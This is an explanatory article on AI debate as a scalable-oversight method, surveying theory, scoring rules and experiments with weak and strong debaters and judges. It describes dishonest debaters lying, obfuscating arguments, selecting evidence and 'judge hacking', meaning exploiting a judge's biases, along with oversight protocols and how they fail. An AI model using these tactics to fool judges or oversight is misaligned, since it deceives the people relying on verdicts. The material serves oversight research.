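# When AI debate fails: weak debaters, predictable opponents and exploitable scoring

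## What is AI debate, and what does it assume about the debaters?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check without help. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a less capable AI model. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and that decision sets the debaters' rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities have since developed the theory and run experiments.

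Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which looks for ways weaker supervisors can give accurate training signals to stronger systems. Much of today's training relies on people, or models standing in for them, to rate a system's outputs, and this works as long as the rater can tell a good output from a bad one. People can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others that they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. Answers are harder to judge when their flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out the flaws, but its criticism may be flawed too, and then something has to point that out. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by continuing this exchange of objections until the judge has enough information to decide.

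### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

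Games scored as in step 5 are zero-sum, so Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies, and the method depends on this incentive. The designers can't instead reward both debaters whenever both are honest, because they have no definition of honesty to build into the reward. Two debaters with a shared interest could also settle on a consistent pair of lies.

The paper's example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, since this judge would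 have felt sure of Bali and then of Alaska.

The debate leaves out most of what is relevant to the choice, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer. One path can represent the whole tree only if both debaters make their strongest available move at each turn. In the same way, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching a single game.

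Counting primes shows how the narrowing works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000, which determines her count for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two half-counts is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range again, and after about twenty halvings they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test that number.

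Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat the claim as empirical, so it could hold in one setting and fail in another. They reason that a debater must defend a false answer with more false claims, and each one gives the opponent something new to refute. In one of their examples, the debaters can see a photograph of a cat but the judge cannot. Bob says it shows a dog. Alice marks the location of the cat's green eye. Bob calls it a blade of grass, and he must then explain why there is no green above or below it. If the central claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

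The claim is weakest when a conclusion depends on many small pieces of evidence. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a statement that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field support it. If one debater, Alice, says that two thirds of them do, and the statement is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, can check one paper at random from those she counts in favour, and he has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the statement, a single false entry could be enough to create the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. A dishonest debater can also break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent cannot locate the flaw, even knowing that one exists. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen,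 Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises even between debaters of equal ability.

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with computational complexity, which sorts problems by the resources it takes to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one powerful system gives it a solution to check, it can settle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters, Alice wins on question q if she has a statement x that H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal play settles everything in PSPACE, the problems solvable with polynomial memory and no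 limit on time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later showed that the judge needs to inspect only on the order of log n bits of the transcript for an input of n bits. Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies. The 2018 theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and nobody expects trained systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Training signal or check

Debate can serve two purposes, and it can succeed at one while failing at the other.

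When debate is used as a training method, its purpose is to produce a reward. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate. The aim is for that answer to be right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way on mathematics problems. The model plays both the proposer, who offers a solution, and the critic, who attacks it. A weaker judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour the solution, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The experimenters then measure how often the proposer's final answers are correct.

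Debate can check an answer that somebody is about to rely on, and the judge's verdict is then the result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measures how accurate such verdicts are, although the aim is to use them in training. A proposer writes a program or solves a puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The experiment does not use these labels to train the debaters.

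The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) combined both purposes in a 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. In the sketch, an AI research agent learns through a debate game. When it later delivers a paper, a "checker" version of the model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If a single debate passes a flawed paper one time in ten, three independent debates would all pass it one time in a thousand. But if the judge tends to miss that kind of error, the three debates will tend to fail together, and repeating them helps little.

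The kind of error a judge makes also matters in training. A judge who is right in 60% of debates misleads the user four times in ten when used to check answers, but may still be adequate as a source of reward. If the errors are random, a true answer wins 60% of the time on every question, so training favours true answers over many rounds. But if the judge is always right on six questions in ten and always wrong on the other four, the debaters learn to give the wrong answer to those four.

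Training may also lead debaters to arguments that no untrained model would have tried. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters whose training against the judge has converged. Their experiments instead prompt existing language models to argue, and use the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how well debate would work in training, as most earlier experiments did.

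### What experimenters compare debate with

In direct judging, the judge answers alone. In consultancy, one AI system argues unopposed for one answer, though the judge may ask questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common technique of training a model on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

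Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant must defend a false answer half of the time. They therefore also report open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Direct judging is harder to beat when the judge can see more of the relevant material. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had not read the story that the questions were about, and in 91% of debates they began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. Alone, they would have done about as well as by guessing. A judge who can read the story, or work through the proof, starts with much higher accuracy.

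### Verdicts, predictions and proper scoring rules

Most experiments use binary debate, in which two debaters argue for different answers and one wins. The experimenter usually assigns the sides, so one debater has to defend the wrong answer. The 2018 proposal avoided this by letting the debaters choose what to defend.

In prediction-scored debate, a participant states probabilities and is rewarded according to how well those probabilities match a later judgment. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed one such arrangement, in which one model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure, and a second model writes text intended to move the person as far as possible from that prediction. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each subclaim a probability.

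Such protocols need to reward participants for stating the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief, and as strictly proper if doing so always worsens it. The oldest example is the Brier score of 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, say it was devised so that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" it. The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

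Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 80% likely, and her penalty is the squared difference between the probability she states, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If she says 80%, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If she says 100%, it is 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. In general, someone who believes q and says p has an expected penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from uncertainty about the event and does not depend on p. The first is zero only when p equals q, so she minimizes her expected penalty by stating what she believes. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, stating her true belief would no longer guarantee the lowest expected penalty.

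| Stated probability (belief: 80%) | Expected squared error | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under plain distance, the forecaster does best by exaggerating to 100%.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty about whatever event settles the score. If that event is a judge's verdict, a forecaster who thinks an answer is 30% likely to be true but 80% likely to win the judge's approval should report 80%. The argument that the rule rewards honesty also assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

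### What the design takes for granted

The first assumption is that the debaters know more than the judge. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. If he can only guess, and she confines her error to one half each time, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of following it through all twenty halvings. When Irving and colleagues wrote, few AI systems surpassed people at the relevant tasks, so they proposed experiments in which the debaters know more than the judge instead of thinking better, for instance by showing a picture only to the debaters.

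The debaters should also be roughly equal. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies that he cannot refute. The usual remedy is self-play, in which two copies of one model debate, but the copies may still be unequal if speaking first or last gives an advantage. Having them speak simultaneously, or holding the debate twice with the order reversed, removes that difference.

Debate also assumes that neither debater can steer the other's moves. This assumption is less safe when the debaters are two copies of one model, because they are likely to be good at predicting each other. "AI safety via debate" (2018) sees little danger here and even suggests letting each debater read the other's internal activations, since in theory this changes nothing for debaters with unlimited computing power. Predicting the opponent is more useful when the reward depends on predictions, because a debater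 who knows what probability its opponent will state can pick a claim for which that probability is wrong.

Finally, the judge must be good enough for the score to track the truth. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. Irving and colleagues infer from the complexity analogy that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can achieve, but they leave it to experiment to determine whether people are above that threshold. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's biases. Zero-sum scoring does not prevent this, because a mistaken verdict transfers reward from one debater to the other just as a correct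 one does.

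## Why might weak debaters fail to help a stronger judge?

A judge may be better at the task than both debaters, for example when a company has a large model judge arguments written by small, cheap ones, or when a specialist reads arguments from a model that knows less about the subject. This inverted-capability regime removes the main reason for trusting a short debate, which is that it can stand in for the full set of arguments if both debaters play well. A professional who watches two beginners play Go learns little about which opening move was best, even if the beginners are evenly matched. Irving and colleagues knew that no practical system would play optimally, but they hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest and would only sometimes miss an argument. They called this hope "far from a solid argument".

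Discussions of the judge's ability usually concern the minimum needed for debate to help, as in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The effect of debate is less obvious when the judge already has more knowledge than the debaters can provide.

### Free information and the ideal judge

Decision theory suggests that reading a weak debate should at worst be useless. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage and I. J. Good with separate proofs that free information never has negative expected value for someone who updates beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule of probability theory. The proof is short. Let a be a verdict, s the true state of affairs, e the transcript and u(a, s) the payoff. Then:

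Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

The left side describes a judge that picks the best verdict given the transcript, and the right side describes a judge that picks one verdict without reading it. The left side cannot be smaller, because a judge that has read the transcript can still give the verdict it would have given without reading it.

That last step requires a judge that can ignore the debate. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for an agent that has to act on it. A debate judge has to act on the debate if it is instructed to name whoever argued better, whatever it thinks of the answers. The theorem also assumes that the judge's choices do not affect the facts it is trying to learn. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in games where those choices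 do affect the facts. The assumption holds for a single transcript from fixed debaters but not during training, because the debaters adapt their arguments to the verdicts.

Where these conditions hold, a weak debate can harm only a less-than-ideal judge. Such a judge might trust the debaters too much, mistake selected evidence for a fair sample, or neglect its own work on the question while reading the debate.

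Selected evidence can mislead even when every item is true. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a judge that updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. Suppose that 90 of the 100 papers on a treatment favour it, and a debater presents five of the other ten. Five papers drawn at random would all be unfavourable about once in 300,000 draws, so a judge that mistook these for a random sample would abandon the treatment. But the debater chose them because they were unfavourable, so they show only that at least five such papers exist.

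The theorem does not account for the attention that information takes up, so a judge can do worse with more information without contradicting it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports that defenders of the principle explain apparent exceptions this way, by arguing that using the information had a hidden drawback. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models the drawback explicitly, with an agent that loses utility for each piece of evidence it processes and stops when it has enough. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time after working on a problem for ten minutes and 72% of the time after five. If it spends the other five minutes reading the opinions of two debaters who know less than it does, it may well finish below 80%.

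### An 80% judge and a 65% debater

Misplaced trust in a debater can make a judge less accurate. Suppose, for example, that each question has two possible answers, equally likely in advance. The judge alone is right 80% of the time and is equally confident on every question. A debater gives its honest opinion, which is right 65% of the time, and its errors are independent of the judge's.

| | Debater right | Debater wrong |
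|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 52% | 28% |
| Judge wrong | 13% | 7% |

They disagree in 28% + 13% = 41% of cases, and the judge is right in 28/41, or 68%, of those. An ideal judge therefore keeps its own answer when they disagree. It also has no reason to change its answer when they agree, so its accuracy stays at 80%.

The judge does learn when it is more likely to be wrong. If the debater agrees, the judge is right 52/59, or 88%, of the time. It can now state 88% or 68% confidence where it used to state 80% throughout. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 to

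0.59 × (52/59) × (7/59) + 0.41 × (28/41) × (13/41) ≈ 0.150,

and lower is better.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives a general result that explains why the Brier score improves and accuracy does not. Every decision problem has a convex function G, where G(q) is the expected payoff from acting as well as possible on belief q. For choosing between two answers, G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is a straight line above one half. If evidence splits a belief of 80% into 88% and 68%, both lie on that line, so the average payoff stays the same. The Brier score's G curves everywhere, so any informative split improves the expected score.

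Now suppose the judge defers to the debater in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. It will be right in 72.5% of cases: the 52% in which both were already right, half of the 28% in which only the judge was, and half of the 13% in which only the debater was. If it always deferred, it would be right 65% of the time, like the debater. Real judges sometimes lose accuracy in debates. One model judge tested by Carro and colleagues went from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the drop (p = .068), and the debaters in that experiment were stronger than the judge.

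Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because two models trained on similar data may share misconceptions. The next table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 65% and varies how often both models are wrong.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Judge right when they agree | Judge right when they disagree | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 100% | 64% | 0.127 |
| 7% (independent) | 41% | 88% | 68% | 0.150 |
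| 10% | 35% | 85% | 71% | 0.156 |
| 15% | 25% | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| 20% | 15% | 76% | 100% | 0.153 |

As the overlap grows from 0% to 15%, the gain in calibration shrinks to zero. At 15%, the debater agrees with the judge 75% of the time whether the judge is right or wrong, so agreement gives the judge no information. Above 15%, disagreement becomes evidence that the judge is right. In the last row, the debater never catches the judge's mistakes, so any disagreement means the judge is right.

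In every row, the judge alone is 80% accurate and the debater is 65% accurate. The share of cases in which only the judge is right is therefore always 15 percentage points larger than the share in which only the debater is right, so giving way in half of the disagreements always lowers accuracy by 7.5 points. Shared errors can remove the benefit of listening to a weak debater without reducing the harm from believing it too often.

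The rule that the judge should never switch holds only if the judge is equally confident on every question. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and guesses on the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. If it can identify the questions it is guessing on, it should follow the 65% debater on those, which raises its accuracy to about 84% (67.5% + 16.25%). Several weak debaters can also outweigh a stronger judge. If three independent 65% debaters all disagree with an 80% judge, the judge is right only 38% of the time and should switch, although three copies of one model are unlikely to be that independent.

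### Testimony and claims the judge can check

A debater who says only "This program is wrong" is offering testimony, which is worth as much as the debater's record. If the debater says "Line 12 divides by zero when the list is empty", the judge can test the claim, and the debater's record then no longer matters. Elasky and colleagues use this distinction to explain why critics helped judges that treated criticism as something to verify, but not judges that summarised it as testimony.

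A weak debater can help a strong judge with a problem like factoring, because checking a factor is much easier than finding one. For example, a judge may mistake 8,633 for a prime number. A debater with little mathematical ability, trying divisors at random, may find through persistence or luck that 8,633 = 89 × 97, and the judge can confirm this in seconds.

A critic can even raise the judge's accuracy when its verdicts are no better than a coin toss. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are faulty. The judge alone passes 15 of the faulty ones and rejects 5 of the sound ones, so it classifies 80 correctly. The critic objects to every program, so its verdicts are right only half the time. But in 40% of the faulty programs, independent of what the judge noticed, its objection identifies a real fault. Six of these are programs the judge had passed. If the judge checks every objection correctly, it now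 classifies 86 programs correctly.

The judge has to check objections reliably, because this critic also raises false objections to the 45 sound programs that the judge had passed. If one false objection in ten fools the judge, it wrongly rejects 4.5 of these sound programs on average. It also rejects 0.9 faulty programs for a bad reason, and ends with 82.4 correct verdicts. If one in six fools the judge, the critic no longer helps.

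The benefit also shrinks as the judge improves. Of the 20 real faults the critic finds, 14 are in programs the judge had already rejected. A judge that missed only 5 faulty programs instead of 15 would gain 2 correct verdicts from the same critic instead of 6. This fits a result from Kenton and colleagues, who handicapped the judge in their mathematics training and found that extra rounds of debate then helped more.

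A weak debater is better placed to correct a judge who has accepted a faulty program than one who has rejected a sound program. Pointing out a single fault can be enough to show that a program is wrong. No single line shows that a program is right, so a debater defending a sound one would have to explain why the supposed fault is harmless, which may take as much understanding as writing the program.

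Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at classifying answers, which seems to leave no role for a weaker critic. Where debate helped in their experiments, the judges' scores ended within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judges were mostly adopting the critic's verdict. A judge that filtered individual claims could in principle do better than the critic or the judge alone. In all five pairings, the debater was also better than the judge at solving the problems, so the experiment did not include a critic that was weaker overall but sometimes found a real fault.

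In binary debate with assigned sides, a debater's testimony gives the judge no information, because a debater assigned to attack an answer will call it wrong whatever it believes. The judge can learn only from the content of the arguments. This protects an ideal judge from a weak debater's opinions, but the judge also loses the small gain in calibration from the 80/65 example.

### Whose answer reaches the user

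Weak debaters might seem less useful in a prediction-scored protocol than in binary debate. In *AI safety via market making*, the developers train a predictor and an adversary, then deploy the predictor without the adversary or the judge. If the predictor is right 65% of the time, so are the answers users get, however good the judge was. When binary debate serves as a check, users get the judge's verdict. A discerning judge that is right 80% of the time on its own stays at 80%, and one that gives way to the debaters in half of their disagreements is still right 72.5% of the time.

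The predictor's 65% accuracy may not measure how well it could answer the question itself, because it is trained to predict the judge's eventual opinion. Suppose that opinion is right 80% of the time, and the predictor matches it in 75% of cases, with misses that are unrelated to whether the judge is right. The predictor is then right in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of cases. A perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time, the same as the judge, but it could still be worth using if the judge is a person whose time is expensive.

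This comparison changes both the scoring and how the result is used. Binary debate used as a training method also deploys the debater's answer, and a prediction-scored protocol could give its forecasts to the judge and let the judge decide. The results below are for an 80% judge that uses the information ideally and a 65% debater or predictor.

| | Debater's or predictor's answer deployed | Judge's verdict deployed |
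|---|---|---|
| Binary debate | 65% | 80% |
| Prediction-scored debate | 65% | 80% |

The claim that weak debaters do worse under prediction scoring holds only when one setup in the comparison gives the user the predictor's answer and the other gives the judge's verdict. The difference comes from which answer the user gets, not from the scoring.

Prediction scoring can even have the advantage when the judge decides, because the judge learns more from a stated probability than from a stated side. Suppose the 65% predictor is 95% sure on a quarter of the questions and 55% sure on the rest, and is right at those rates. A judge who is right 80% of the time and equally confident on every question should follow the predictor on the first group and ignore it on the second. Their combined accuracy is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 80%, or about 84%. In an assigned binary debate, both debaters argue as if certain,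 so the judge never sees which questions the weak system knows well. This advantage requires a predictor that forecasts the truth. A market-making predictor forecasts the judge's own opinion, which is much less useful to the judge.

The debater also only starts at 65%, and training may raise its accuracy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this process in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, counting the proposer's wrong answers rather than the judge's wrong verdicts. Their debaters don't know how the judge decides and must learn it from one verdict per question. In some of their cases, debaters that oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This suggests that competition isn't always the best way to teach a weak system.

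Lechner and colleagues also find that the judge's errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. They construct problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if every verdict is accurate. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt except in k corrupted rounds, the best methods make about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst cases, but they matter for a judge that is wrong one time in five. If the judge is better than the debaters, developers can also train the weak system directly on the judge's answers, so debate has to produce better results than that training does.

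### When one debater is weaker than the other

An unequal debate can fail even if one debater is very capable. If Alice is strong and Bob is weak, the judge may take Bob's silence about her lies as confirmation. Irving and colleagues rely on this inference in their game about a hidden photograph, where each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so the judge can infer that she is telling the truth if he doesn't reveal it, but only if Bob knows the colour.

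Bob's silence is stronger evidence for Alice's claim if he refutes false claims more often. Suppose her claim is equally likely to be true or false, and Bob refutes a false claim with probability r and never refutes a true one. If he stays silent, the probability that the claim is true is 1/(2 − r), which is 91% if he refutes 90% of false claims and 59% if he refutes 30%. A judge that assumes the 90% rate when the real rate is 30% will be 91% confident in unrefuted claims that are true only 59% of the time, whereas without Bob it would know that nobody had checked them.

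Bob's weakness also changes Alice's incentives. If two honest debaters would each win half the time, Alice gains from lying when more than half of her lies succeed. If Bob refutes 30% of her lies and the judge notices none on its own, 70% succeed and she does better by lying. If the judge notices 40% of the lies that Bob misses, Alice is caught 58% of the time and does better by telling the truth. A judge that is stronger than both debaters can therefore make up for some of the imbalance between them. The danger is greatest when Alice is stronger than the judge and Bob is weaker than the judge, because then neither Bob nor the judge can reliably catch her.

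Bob can lose even if Alice never lies. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, the debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge with limited patience. Some questions are unfair to one side. If an answer is correct only when ten separate facts all hold, its defender must reveal all ten, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. The defender still wins with enough turns, because both debaters in this model know every fact. But if Bob has a 90% chance of knowing each fact, he knows all ten only 35% of the time. If he is missing one, and the judge thinks it is equally likely to be true or false, the judge's confidence in the correct answer rises no higher than 50%.

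Kovařík and Carey discuss sub-optimal debaters as a problem for future work, outside their proofs. They expect new kinds of fallacious argument, and stronger debaters winning even from positions that favour their weaker opponents. They also warn that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, as they note people do in Go. A losing player has little to lose from a confusing position, where either side may blunder. In a debate, this also confuses the judge, who has to follow the argument before deciding whether it matters. To model unequal ability, Kovařík and Carey suggest giving two copies of the same debating algorithm different amounts of computation.

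A later paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses part of this problem. As Elasky and colleagues summarise its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from using exponentially more. Alice's extra computing power then gives her no advantage, but only if Bob has the knowledge and skill to carry out the honest strategy. Lechner and colleagues similarly point out that, in debate theory generally, proving that a winning strategy exists does not show that a debater can find it.

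## What do experiments find as the judge catches up with the debaters?

In most debate experiments the debaters are stronger than the judge, and only the size of their lead varies. Kenton and colleagues tested an unusually wide range of strengths in 2024, using several judges and including some debaters weaker than the judge. The tasks covered reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges did somewhat better with stronger debaters. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate offered little over direct judging, and it could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly.

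Later experimenters changed the design in ways that make the effect of the gap between judge and debaters easier to see. Kenton and colleagues had made one debater oppose whatever answer the other chose, but Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had every model play both judge and debater.

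### People and small models as judges

In the work of Carro and colleagues, the gap between debaters and judges was widest when Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and members of the public judged. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. One copy of Claude argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. Five experiments, including consultancy and group judging, produced 507 human judgments.

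Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with no detectable change. Part of the contrast is due to the groups' starting points, because the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing and the consultancy group did not. The percentages imply that one group had about 90 people and the other about 80, so chance could produce the difference between their final scores.

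Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. They were right 58.4% of the time, which the experimenters could not distinguish from guessing. After a debate, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter of judgments were that confident, so a developer who acted on those alone would need another way to settle the remaining questions.

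Small open models are also far weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, but debate did not help them. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < .01) after it read the debates, which is no better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also became less accurate, though not significantly. So even when the gap between judge and debaters is large, debate can help only if the judge can tell which arguments to believe.

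Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested small judges on questions the judges could rarely answer alone. The researchers gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to two strong models and kept 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model defended its answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific claim on which their disagreement depended. After each turn, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's, and the exchange ended once they agreed. The judge, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the final answer.

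| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

Seeing the two proposed answers could explain the rise from 19.6% to 49.2% without any benefit from debate, because a coin toss between them would be right half of the time. The judges did better when they read the same models' arguments without any exchange. Disagreement resolution did better still, although a user who knew which model was stronger could have beaten it on average by taking that model's answer.

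The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate depended on the judge. For one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the judges on each dataset by their accuracy alone. Averaged over only three datasets, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. One likely reason is that the judge rarely overrules the two models when they agree. GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. A better judge can beat chance when choosing between two opposing arguments, but it adds little if it also accepts whatever the models agree on.

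### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested smaller gaps between judge and debaters, using judges that could see the whole problem. Their paper covers 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and they later added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The judge labelled a proposer's answer correct or incorrect after seeing one of four things: the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence of it (consultancy), the answer with a single critique, or a full debate with rebuttals.

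Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two labels. A perfect judge scores 1. The F1 score for a label combines precision and recall: F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of the cases that should get the label to which the judge gives it.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
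|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
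| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic rows, the larger Qwen pair on maths and code, and gpt-oss on maths. The gpt-oss result is weaker than it looks, because letting the proposer defend its answer lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only brought it back to 0.746. Compared with a judge that saw only the answer, debate had a clear lead in four rows.

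The debaters' lead at solving problems does not predict which pairs benefit from debate. On code, the larger Qwen debater solved 73.7% of the problems and its judge 65.2%, and debate beat consultancy by 14 points. The smaller Qwen debater had a wider lead, 65.2% to 52.0%, but debate did not help its judge. The critic's lead at classifying answers fits the code and logic results better. It was less than one point for the smaller Qwen pair and slightly negative for gpt-oss, the two pairs that showed no gain in the original paper. The samples are only large enough to rule out gains above about three to five points.

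The judges in those two pairs also checked answers less often when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the answer itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancy transcripts but only 31% of debates. It checked 67% of the time when it saw only the answer, and adding a single critique reduced this to 16%. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate, and from 61% to 25% when a critique was added to the answer. In the three pairs that benefited, judges checked between 78% and 100% of the time. The two pairs that didn't benefit lacked both a better critic and a judge that kept checking, so five pairings are not enough to tell which matters more.

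These rates cover only verdicts that turned out correct, so they do not reveal how judges behave when the critic misleads them. The post gives some evidence on that:

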